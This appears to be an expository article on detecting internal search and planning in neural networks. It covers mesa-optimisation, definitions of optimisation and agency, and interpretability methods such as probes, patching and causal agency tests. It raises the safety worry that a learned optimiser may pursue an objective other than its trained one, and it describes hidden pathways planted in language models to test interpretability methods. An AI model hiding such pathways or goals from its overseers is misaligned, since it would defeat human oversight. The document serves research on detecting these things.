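# Detecting search and planning inside neural networks without decoding what they represent

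## What is internal search, and why look for it without decoding a network's thoughts?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A chess network might consider several moves, estimate where each one leads and play the most promising. This is an example of *search*, which means choosing an output by generating or narrowing down candidates and using some evaluation of them. The network might instead use a very large stock of *heuristics*, which are stored rules that map a situation to a response without comparing alternatives, such as "in a position like this, play a move like that". Both methods can produce the same move. Researchers have been trying to tell which one a given network uses, and some hope to do so without first finding out what the network's internal states mean.

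### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. The input, such as a chess position, a picture or a stretch of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. A unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 and passes on 2. The numbers that units pass on are called *activations*, and the next layer takes them as input and applies its own weights. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. When the output is an action, such as a move in a game, the rule that maps the system's observations to its actions is its *policy*.

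The weights usually start out random. A training program then adjusts them by gradient descent. It scores the network's outputs against some objective, works out which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes and repeats the process, often millions of times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations differ with every input.

No one writes down the procedure that the network ends up following. Programmers choose an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm sets the weights. Kästner and Crook (2024) conclude that it often remains unknown how such a network's structure turns inputs into outputs, because its organisation is complex and machine-learned. Reading the source code does not help much, since it describes multiplication and addition and could be identical for a network that searches and one that does not. Finding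 out whether a particular network searches therefore requires investigating the trained network.

### Search as something inside the system

Much of the later work starts from a definition proposed in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Useful behaviour alone does not make a system an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no algorithm; the optimiser was the person who searched through possible designs and chose the cap. An image-classifying network is generally similar. Training optimised it to make few errors, but the network need not optimise anything itself.

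There can thus be two optimisers. The training program is always one, because it searches through possible weights. The network it produces may be another, in which case it is a *learned optimiser*, or mesa-optimiser, a term Hubinger and colleagues coined using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". They mean only that the network's own computation is an optimisation algorithm, not that a small agent lives somewhere inside the network. They give the example of TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built in a tree search over its internal representation of future states, and suggest that training could conceivably produce something similar in a network without a built-in search.

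The definition of search refers to internal structure because any behaviour can be described as pursuing an objective. Any system, even a brick, scores perfectly on the objective "1 if the system does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise".

Newer work uses a looser definition of search. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe it as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion, without requiring the network to store its objective explicitly. They want to tell reliably whether a network is an optimiser and what its true goal is. A method might detect an optimiser without identifying its goal.

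Interest in detecting search comes largely from safety concerns, because a learned optimiser could competently pursue an objective other than the one its programmers trained it on. Whether search makes a network dangerous is an open question. Hubinger and colleagues said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a network to have the coherent but unsafe objectives that worried them.

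### Optimisation seen from outside

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system by what it does. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It repeatedly moves its estimate, *x*, downhill on the function (*x*² − 2)², which is lowest where *x*² equals 2. At *x* = 1 the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004. After many steps the program settles at about 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program heads back to the same answer. If they overwrite it with −1, the program settles at about −1.41421 instead,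 so the original answer's basin of attraction doesn't include every estimate. Most software would crash or return a wrong result after such a change.

A ball rolling in a valley passes Flint's test, and so does a growing tree, which puts out new branches after someone cuts off the old ones. Moving billiard balls fail, because displacing one changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap also fails, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Hubinger and colleagues gave a different reason for excluding the bottle cap. The two definitions differ on the tree. Hubinger and colleagues hold that plants merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while Flint considers a tree a robust optimising system and thinks it makes no sense to ask which part does the optimising.

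The outside view is hard to apply inside a network, because convergence is too easy to find there to serve as the mark of search. Flint lists a network that identifies faces as an AI system but not an optimising one. But *Searching for Search* (Kees and Janus, 2022) considers only the computation within an image classifier. The classifier takes in a huge variety of pictures, full of noise and irrelevant detail, and layer by layer narrows each one down to a label such as "cat". A little extra noise usually leaves the label unchanged. Read loosely, this is movement from a broad set of starting points to a small set of end points despite disturbance, but it is not the kind of process people have in mind when they worry about learned optimisers.

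### Selection and control

Conversely, a system can be very good at reaching a target without comparing any candidates. In *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, Demski (2019) argued that the word "optimiser" conflates two kinds of process. A selection process can generate any candidate, get feedback on its quality, and try again; only the final choice counts. A control process gets only one path through the world, so every decision along the way matters and the alternatives remain hypothetical.

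A thermostat is a controller that senses the temperature and switches the heating on when the room is too cold. If someone opens a window, it compensates, so the room and thermostat together look like an optimising system in Flint's sense, but nothing in the thermostat corresponds to a candidate. A chess engine is also a controller in the game, because it cannot take a move back. But it chooses each move by running a selection process that evaluates a great many continuations. Demski regards this as the best known way to make a powerful controller.

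Demski's guided missile may track its target with a simple *world model* (information about what each action leads to) and then steer by formula, though Demski was not sure how real missiles work. Such a missile would have a goal and a model of its surroundings but do no search. So finding a world model in a network does not show that the network searches.

Demski thought it was not obviously right to leave controllers out, and suspected that systems become agent-like at some point short of explicit search. The distinction between selection and control is also informal. Selection is mostly about what happens inside a process, while control is mostly about how well the process does from outside, so they may be two ways of analysing the same object as much as two classes of object.

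Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, drew the distinction differently, according to where the candidates are. Someone who wants the heaviest rock in a pile that does not exceed a reference weight can compare the rocks on a balance, one after another. Or they can weigh every rock first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same algorithm there, on a map of the rocks. A chess network cannot try moves on the board during a forward pass, so any candidates it compares must exist as activations, on a map inside the network. Wentworth ends by asking how to recognise such a map or a search algorithm running on it, which is more or less the detection problem.

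None of these proposals has become the agreed definition. *Defining optimization*, an undated overview of the topic, treats finding one as a core research problem and adds that even a formal definition might not be enough to decide actual cases.

### Counting in bits

There is a standard way to say how much narrowing-down a choice involves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and comparing that with the number of all possible outcomes:

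bits of optimisation = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a chess position allows 32 moves. Finding the single best one takes 5 bits of optimisation, because 32 is 2⁵. Finding any of the best four takes 3 bits, because 4 in 32 is 1 in 8. Three such choices in a row give 32³ = 32,768 possible sequences, and finding the best sequence takes 15 bits. In general, picking the best of 2^*N* candidates takes *N* bits of optimisation.

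The measure needs a ranking of outcomes, which an observer may have to guess. It also measures only how rare a result is, not how valuable it is. *How to measure optimisation power* calculates that a one-in-a-million solution scores 19.9 bits, and points out that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

The bigger limitation for detecting search is that bits measure the size of the target but not how the system hit it. A network that has stored the best move for this position also scores 5 bits. Yudkowsky touches on this when he remarks that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, built the machine once, but it had to optimise every game individually. A network that searches does some of the narrowing during the forward pass, whereas one that relies on heuristics only retrieves the result of narrowing done in training.

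Mixtures are probably more realistic than either extreme. Kees and Janus suggest asking where the bits come from. In the 32-move position, a stored rule might eliminate 24 moves, supplying 2 bits, and a comparison of the remaining eight would supply the other 3. They also give a reason to expect a mixture in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Information in a transformer moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers, which limits the number of consecutive steps in a single forward pass. An algorithm that lists every possibility and checks each in turn will soon exceed that limit. Search that does fit would have to shrink the problem first, and may look little like the textbook version.

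### Structure first, meaning later

Decoding a network means finding out what its activations represent. Researchers usually look for *features*. A feature is a single unit, or a direction (a particular pattern across many activations), that responds to one identifiable thing. In a chess network, for example, they might hope to find the direction for "the white king is in check". According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a model's conceptual understanding emerges when it forms such features.

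A researcher looking for search without decoding content first tries to show that the network holds several alternatives, that something ranks them, and that the output follows the ranking. The researcher asks what the alternatives are only afterwards. Similarly, someone who knows no Hungarian can still tell a Hungarian knockout tournament chart from a page of a Hungarian phone book by its layout.

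Looking for search without decoding a network's thoughts still requires some interpretation, because calling one group of activations candidates and another a score assigns each a role. An experimenter can test those roles by intervening, for example by raising the supposed score of a rejected option and seeing whether the network now picks it. The test works even if the experimenter doesn't know what the option represents, such as the chess move "knight takes bishop".

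The main reason to look for search without decoding a network's thoughts is that its concepts may differ from ours. In the position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that they do, and conclude that people will need new words for what machines represent. Some evidence for the assumption comes from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it that appear to go beyond existing chess knowledge. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that exemplified these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. So human and machine concepts do seem to differ, at least in chess, but this makes decoding slow and uncertain more than hopeless, since people could learn despite the difference.

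Kees and Janus point out a further difficulty specific to search, which is that the candidates need not be moves or plans. A chess player often looks for threats first, because any good plan has to deal with them, and a network might likewise search over constraints on the solution. An experimenter looking for a list of moves in such a network would not find one and might wrongly conclude that the network does not search.

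*High-level interpretability* (2023) is a research agenda that comes close to a plan for working from structure. It aims to list the properties that any objective inside a network must have, which it calls the objective's "shape", and to develop methods that scan the network for anything with those properties. An objective here is the criterion by which a system selects its actions, such as the evaluation function that directs a chess engine's tree search or the constant in a thermostat that represents the ideal temperature. The agenda therefore covers heuristic systems as well as ones that search.

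Even its first experiments relied on choosing specific content to look for. The researchers studied networks that steer a mouse through a maze, one of which had learned to go to a piece of cheese. They had no way to locate the part that selects actions, so they guessed from the architecture that it was in the middle or later layers. They then trained *probes*, small models that predict some fact from a network's activations, to predict where the cheese was. In those layers, the probes did better on the cheese-seeking network than on an untrained network or one that didn't need the cheese's position. This fits the idea that the cheese's position is part of the objective. But the researchers chose to look for cheese, and they already knew the network's objective. Their list of properties was also still too weak to distinguish an objective from other information used to choose an action, such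 as facts about the maze.

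## Which measurements could reveal search, and how can each mislead?

A network that searches and one that follows stored rules can give the same answers on every familiar problem. A test for search must therefore use a situation where the two would behave differently. Three small maze programs illustrate such situations.

### Three programs with the same answers

The maze has two rows of three cells, with A1, B1 and C1 on the bottom and A2, B2 and C2 on top. A wall separates B1 from B2, and all other neighbouring cells are connected, so the six cells form a ring. The task is to get from A1 to C1. The short way is two steps right, and the long way is up, right, right and down. The example also includes a few similar mazes, all with the direct way open.

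Three programs output "right, right" for the same maze. The first is a lookup table that stores the answer to each maze. The second follows a greedy rule, stepping towards the goal if the way is open and stepping back otherwise. The third uses breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start in rounds. In round one it lists the cells one step away, B1 and A2. In round two it lists the cells two steps away, finds the goal C1 among them and traces the route back.

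Suppose that breadth-first search normally has time for two rounds. Three changes then separate the programs:

| Program | A new wall closes the way from B1 to C1 | The new wall stays, and the program gets four rounds | Original maze, four rounds, but an experimenter deletes a stored candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Has no entry for this maze; if it uses the closest one, it answers "right, right" and hits the wall | Same wrong answer | Stores only a finished answer, so deleting it leaves nothing to output |
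| Greedy rule | Goes to B1, back to A1, to B1 again | Keeps going back and forth | Stores no candidates |
| Breadth-first search | Has not reached C1 when time runs out | Reaches C1 in round four and outputs the long way | Without B1 on its list, outputs the long way although the short way is open |

None of these tests is enough by itself. A different greedy program could measure the straight-line distance to the goal from each neighbouring cell and step to the cell with the shortest distance. This program does search, because it compares candidates, but it looks only one step ahead. If an experimenter deletes B1 from its list at the first step, it moves up and continues along the long way, just as breadth-first search does. Once the new wall is added, though, it moves back and forth between A1 and B1 forever. Deleting a candidate can therefore show that a program compares options, but not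 how far ahead it looks.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network with loops and a chain without loops that respond to every input with the same probabilities after a fixed delay, so someone who only sets the input and reads the output at that moment can't tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit is enough to distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

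### How much the experimenter has to know

Researchers have six main ways to look for such differences in a network. The table lists them roughly in order of how much the experimenter must know about the problem and about what the network's states might represent, starting with the least.

| Method | What the experimenter does | What search predicts | What content the experimenter supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
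| Extra time | Lets the network repeat its calculation more often | It solves harder problems | A way to mark answers and to make harder problems |
| Ablation | Sets some activations to zero or to their average | Problems that need comparison fail, easier ones survive | The same, plus a choice of what to remove |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another | The choice changes as if an option had become better or worse | Pairs of inputs with a known difference |
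| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to the activations | Promoting an option makes the network act on it | Examples with and without some property |
| Probe | Trains a small model to predict a fact from activations | Future steps or rejected options are predictable | A label for every example |
| Reading the weights | Works out the algorithm from the weights | Some parts produce candidates, others score them and choose | A meaning for nearly every part involved |

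The order is rough because the same method can require more or less knowledge of what the network represents, depending on how an experimenter uses it. Patching a whole layer requires little knowledge of what is in it, but patching only the score of a particular chess move requires finding that score first.

### Extra time

Extra time is easiest to give to a recurrent network, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, because the experimenter can run more repetitions than the network had in training. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), networks trained on small mazes with 20 repetitions solved about half of a set of larger mazes. With five more repetitions, they solved more than 70%. A network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban also does better with extra time.

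In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) gave their networks a fresh copy of the maze at every repetition and trained them to improve partial solutions from any stage. After training only on 9 × 9 mazes, the networks solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes on average, and 74% of 201 × 201 mazes.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) found a simpler description of this search-like behavior in one of these networks. The network's output matched *dead-end filling* on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including many that both got wrong. Dead-end filling repeatedly blocks any cell with only one exit, other than the start and the goal, until only the route remains. It benefits from more rounds on larger mazes, but it never proposes a route or compares two.

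In the ring maze, dead-end filling would find the long way after the new wall goes up, because B1 becomes a dead end. In the original maze, both ways are open and no cell is a dead end, so it would wrongly leave all six cells in the answer. The real network also left loops in its answers, and running it for more than 30 repetitions did not help.

Dead-end filling describes the network only approximately. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start cell to have several exits, the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, though dead-end filling would still have solved them. They concluded that the network had only partly learned an algorithm. Dead-end filling is also arguably a kind of search, because blocking cells narrows down the candidates. The extra-time test cannot settle whether it is, because the test detects any repeated useful work.

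The test can also miss search, because recurrent networks often "overthink", meaning that their answers get worse when they run for much longer than in training. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent puzzle solver. On Sudokus with only one row or one cell blank, the model often found the answer and then spoiled it, and it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. Yet *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this model and other recurrent ones steadily corrected cells over 16 steps, while the non-recurrent baselines stayed at more than 30 wrong cells. A drop in accuracy with extra time may therefore mean only that the network is outside the range of difficulty or running time it trained on. In Bansal and colleagues' maze networks, supplying the maze again at every repetition prevented the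 decline.

Failures caused by a limit on output length can also be informative. Language models that accept images can solve many picture mazes, and *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) measured a 96% success rate for GPT-5.5. But the models solved them by listing steps in text, and they failed when the path was too long for the text they could write. The search, if it was search, happened in that text, so these results are weak evidence about what happens in a single forward pass.

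### Probes

To train a probe, an experimenter records a network's activations on many inputs, labels each input with some fact and fits a small model that predicts the label from the activations. The experimenter then tests the probe on new inputs. In a probe for look-ahead in chess, the label might be the move the network's side will play two turns later. The experimenter has to supply these future moves in human notation, so the probe can find only plans that fit that notation. Researchers have used such probes on a chess network, and they disagree about what similar probes show in language models.

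A successful probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing each probe with one trained on a *control task*, which has meaningless labels. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. In the control task, every word received a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

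| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum of activations) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the small network can memorise nearly any labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the activations. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the solution.

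The control is valid only if success on random tags comes entirely from the probe, but activations usually reveal which word is present, and the word determines its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection after its method reached 74.48% on such a control. That score made the method look like the least selective probe, whereas the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

Another common baseline is a network of the same design with random weights. If a probe does just as well on that network, the information probably came straight from the input and training contributed little. Neither baseline rules out every shortcut, so the control has to suit the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states would lead to a right answer when patched into another run. States from early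 in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting how early a state was. One control shuffled the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main results outperformed this control. A probe for future steps in a maze needs similar care, because the direction of the goal alone often predicts the next few turns.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a probe for "king safety" in a chess network, which might really detect the number of pieces on the board. The network may also use information for something other than search. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that earlier studies decoded which cells connect from the activations of transformers trained on mazes. A network needs such a map whether it compares routes or fills in dead ends. *Interaction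 Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026), which studied networks that solve mazes and Sudokus, used decoding only to decide when to examine the network, and disturbed the network to find out which positions influenced later ones.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Suppose a network solves the ring maze. An experimenter can run it once with the short way open and once with the new wall blocking it, then copy some activations from the second run into the first. If the network now outputs the long way although the short way is open, those activations carry something that determines the choice. Repeating this with smaller and smaller groups of activations narrows down where it is. The experimenter needs to know that the wall is what differs between the two inputs, but not how the network represents the wall.

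Unlike ablation, which shows only what stops working, steering can show what a change to the activations brings about. A simple way to find a steering direction is to average the activations over inputs that have some property and subtract the average over inputs that lack it. The experimenter then adds a multiple of this difference to the activations during a new run. If a network has a score for each option, adding the right direction should make it choose an option it had rejected.

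An intervention can hit something important without changing the output. Bansal and colleagues replaced all of a network's stored state with zeros after it had solved a maze, and it solved the maze again. When they swapped in the state from a different maze, the network went back to solving the maze in its input. When they moved the goal two steps, it corrected the route within a few repetitions. Someone who checked only the final answer might conclude that the erased activations did nothing. Flint used this kind of robustness to recognise optimising systems from outside, but a network of this design closely imitates dead-end filling, so recovery may not indicate search.

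The opposite error occurs when an intervention produces the predicted change for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that patching often creates states that never occur on real inputs. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and one run gives (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Copying the first number from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found such departures with several common methods. They can be harmless if they don't affect later layers, but they can also activate a pathway through the network that ordinary inputs never use.

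Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could notice when an intervention gives the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on all test prompts. Some interventions then gave the expected answer only because they activated a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two measures of how far the altered state lies from normal states did worse than chance at identifying these misleading successes.

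In a better check, Liu and Chen restricted each unit in the later layers to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. First projecting the activity onto normal combinations helped in only some of those cases.

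For actual research, it matters more how often this happens without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one method's successes on a grammar task depended on such units. That method uses training to find a direction that produces the desired answer, and it was barred from the directions that normally carry the information. Simple patching therefore seems reasonably safe, though checking each unit's range misses abnormal combinations. Optimised interventions deserve more suspicion because the optimisation can settle on anything that produces the desired answer.

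Small samples can also mislead. A study by He and colleagues tested claims about how few components of a language model are enough to carry the answer to a task. When a claim was false but close to the threshold, an estimate from 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time.

### Reading the weights, or comparing networks without reading them

Reading the weights is the most ambitious method, because a correct account of the algorithm would predict behaviour on untried inputs. In a transformer that searches, it might also reveal similar machinery in successive layers. *Searching for Search* notes that a transformer layer cannot pass information back to itself, so a network that evaluates candidates several times has to learn the evaluation separately in several places.

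Two networks can perform the same task in different ways. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, a single component could carry the answer, with 99% accuracy, while another run needed five components, with 97% accuracy. One network may also have no single correct reading. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained tiny networks to compute simple logical functions and found that more than one circuit or algorithm could fit the same network perfectly. Evidence from the weights therefore still needs a test that separates the possible readings, such as trying the network on a new kind of maze.

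In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without describing that algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If there is no consistent difference, the two networks probably share an algorithm.

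One test of the similarity score used hand-built networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Detecting search this way would require a reference network known to search, and knowledge of which parts of both networks matter for the task. A low score would rule out only algorithms like the reference network's.

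### One format at a time

The same limit applies to the other methods. *Searching for Search* describes how attempts to test a broad hypothesis, such as "this network proposes candidates", end up testing a narrower one, such as "this network proposes candidates in a format that a linear probe can find". A negative result is evidence against only the narrower hypothesis.

Search can take many forms, even on the same maze. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) trained a model on five ways of solving the same loop-free mazes. Breadth-first search spreads out from the start, depth-first search follows one corridor and backtracks, and A* search prioritizes cells that seem to lie on a short route to the goal. A two-ended search alternates between start and goal, and dead-end filling may begin far from both. All five find the same path, but a probe for the cells that breadth-first search lists in round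 three would probably miss the other four methods.

*TACIT* (2026) shows the difficulty in a trained network that draws the solution to a maze over a series of time steps. If the network built the path in order, the part near the start should appear first, but in all 20 mazes tested, the beginning, middle and end appeared at the same step. The paper presents this as decisive evidence against sequential search. The result does count against the network drawing each cell of the path as it finds it. But its eight layers can each combine information from the whole maze, and the order in which pixels appear does not reveal what those layers compare before anything is visible.

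A negative result is more informative if researchers first try the test on a network that they know searches. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes how to build such a network by compiling a simple program into its weights, so that the right explanation is known in advance. If a test misses breadth-first search in a compiled network, its failure to find search elsewhere is no evidence that search is absent. If the test does detect it, a negative result elsewhere is some evidence against breadth-first search, although the test could still miss a less tidy implementation in a trained network.

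### Looking for the parts of search

A definition of search broad enough to cover every format would be too broad to test. It would have to include a program that generates options and discards the bad ones; gradient descent, which keeps improving a single option; and binary search, which starts with every option and repeatedly discards half. The options could be actions, outcomes or points along the way. The definition would say roughly that search starts with some set of options, repeatedly turns it into a new set and ends with one action. Almost any layered network that outputs an action fits that description on some reading, so it gives an experimenter nothing specific to look for.

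The alternative is to look for single substeps. *Generating* adds options and *eliminating* removes them. *Evaluating* scores options, while *comparing* ranks them without scores, perhaps inconsistently. *Modifying* changes an option. *Merging* replaces several options with fewer that keep their properties, and *splitting* does the reverse. *Rearranging* regroups or reorders the options, and *thinking*, in a narrow sense, means looking at the input in a new way without changing the options. *Selecting* restricts later steps to some of the options, and eventually to one.

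Each substep of search is easier to define than search as a whole, and researchers who find one can use it as a starting point to look for the next. They could also track a substep through training to see when it appears. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) contains a similar checklist for an agent that pushes boxes onto targets. It has separate items for whether the agent refines its plan over successive steps of computation, revises a plan when the route is blocked, extends plans from both the boxes and the targets, and develops several partial plans in parallel. A network could pass some of these tests and fail others, so separate results are more informative than a single verdict.

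However, the substeps can overlap. Merging two options can be the same operation as modifying one and eliminating the other, so two researchers could correctly describe the same network in different ways. Most substeps also occur without search. For example, an image classifier eliminates labels, and a lookup table selects an entry.

Finding candidates is not enough either, because a model can generate them without using them to choose. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the trees of possible moves that language models wrote out while reasoning about a game. The models explored some lines several moves deep, but a rule that used only the shallow part of the tree best explained their choices. A probe for future moves could easily succeed on such a model, even though the model ignored the deep candidates when choosing.

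It is therefore better to start by looking for single substeps than for search as a whole, but the connections between substeps distinguish search from a collection of the same substeps. In the ring maze, the evidence for such a connection was that deleting B1 from the list changed the resulting route. Changing a candidate or its score inside a network tests for the same connection. This requires knowing more about what the network represents than giving it extra time does, because the experimenter has to locate at least one candidate, but it does not require decoding the rest of the network.

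## Can causal experiments alone show that a system is an agent?

An experimenter can also change what a network's actions do in the outside world, without intervening inside the network, and see whether it starts to act differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal definition of agency on experiments of this kind. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

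A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. Both produce an outcome very well, but only the firm acts as it does because of the outcome. The definition also addresses which part of an optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment, a question that Flint's account of such systems leaves open.

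### Object-level variables and mechanisms

The experiments need a model of what affects what. A *structural causal model* has a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from random noise and the variables that directly affect it. A causal graph has an arrow to each variable from the other variables in its equation. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation, for example with a fixed value.

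*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, uses the example of a Mr Jones, whose sprinkler affects how green his grass is. The sprinkler's state and the grass's greenness are *object-level variables*. Kenton and colleagues give every object-level variable a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The grass's mechanism is the type of grass, and the sprinkler's is Mr Jones's watering policy. Painting the lawn green changes an object-level variable, while replacing it with grass that needs less water changes a mechanism. Mr Jones will probably water less once he knows about the new grass.

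Causal modellers often assume that mechanisms don't affect each other. For instance, the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in every country. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between mechanisms, and they treat an arrow into a policy as their first evidence of an agent. A graph that includes both ordinary variables and variables for their mechanisms is a *mechanised causal graph*.

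Experimenters can measure the mechanisms by running repeated trials. To change a mechanism, they make the same change in every trial, so that the system can learn about it, and then infer the policy from many trials after learning has settled. A change in only one of those later trials is an object-level intervention, and it comes too late for the policy to adapt.

### A mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, and its choice is *D*. The floor is icy, so its new position, *X*, matches its choice with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. *U* is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The object-level graph is *D* → *X* → *U*, and the mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the iciness *p* and the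 cheese distribution *q*.

A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it goes right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left gives a chance of 0.30, so the mouse chooses right. The table shows what an ideal mouse does when the experimenter changes the mechanisms and gives it time to learn.

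| Change | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | Goes right |
| Cheese is usually on the left (*q* = 0.1) | 30% | 70% | Goes left |
| Ice usually reverses its steps (*p* = 0.25) | 30% | 70% | Goes left |
| Cheese arrives in half the trials wherever the mouse is; then *p* falls from 0.75 to 0.25 | 50% throughout | 50% throughout | Keeps its choice |
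| Mouse always ends up on the right; then *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | 90%, then 10% | 90%, then 10% | Keeps its choice |

The mouse's policy responds to both the cheese distribution and the iciness, so the mechanised graph has an arrow from each to the policy. But the mouse adapts to the ice only to get cheese, and it stops adapting once its position no longer affects whether it gets any.

*Terminal edges* capture this difference. An arrow from the mechanism of a variable *W* to the mechanism of a variable *V* is terminal if it meets two conditions. First, *V*'s mechanism must still respond to changes in *W*'s mechanism after the experimenter cuts *W* off from everything *W* affects, which shows that *W* matters for its own sake. Second, *V*'s mechanism must stop responding once the experimenter cuts *V* off from everything *V* affects, which shows that *V* adapts because of its consequences.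 The arrow from the cheese distribution meets the first condition because *U* affects nothing, so there is nothing to cut. It meets the second because the mouse stops responding when its choice has no effect, as the last row of the table shows. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition.

The second condition can exclude some heuristics. Suppose a mouse has a fixed reflex to run towards wherever the cheese usually lies. It would respond to the cheese distribution, but it would still do so when its steps made no difference to where it ended up, so the arrow would not be terminal. The rock, unlike the mouse, does not respond even to the first kind of change, since widening the pipe alters how the flow of water depends on the rock's size but leaves the size the same.

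### From experiments to a game and back

The first of the paper's three algorithms generalises the mouse experiments. For every pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair, and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other's probabilities change. It does this for object-level variables and mechanisms alike, then tests which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

The second algorithm turns the result into a *game graph*, a diagram of who decides what and for which payoff. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. In the mouse example, *D* becomes a decision, *U* a utility and *X* a chance variable. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal edges belong to the same agent, and a graph without terminal edges contains no agents.

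The third algorithm translates a game graph back into a mechanised causal graph. For each decision, it checks whether another variable's mechanism could change the best policy, given what the agent observes, and draws an arrow if so. The arrow is terminal if that variable is one of the agent's utilities and the decision can affect it without going through another of the agent's utilities. For the mouse, this restores both arrows and marks only the one from the cheese distribution as terminal.

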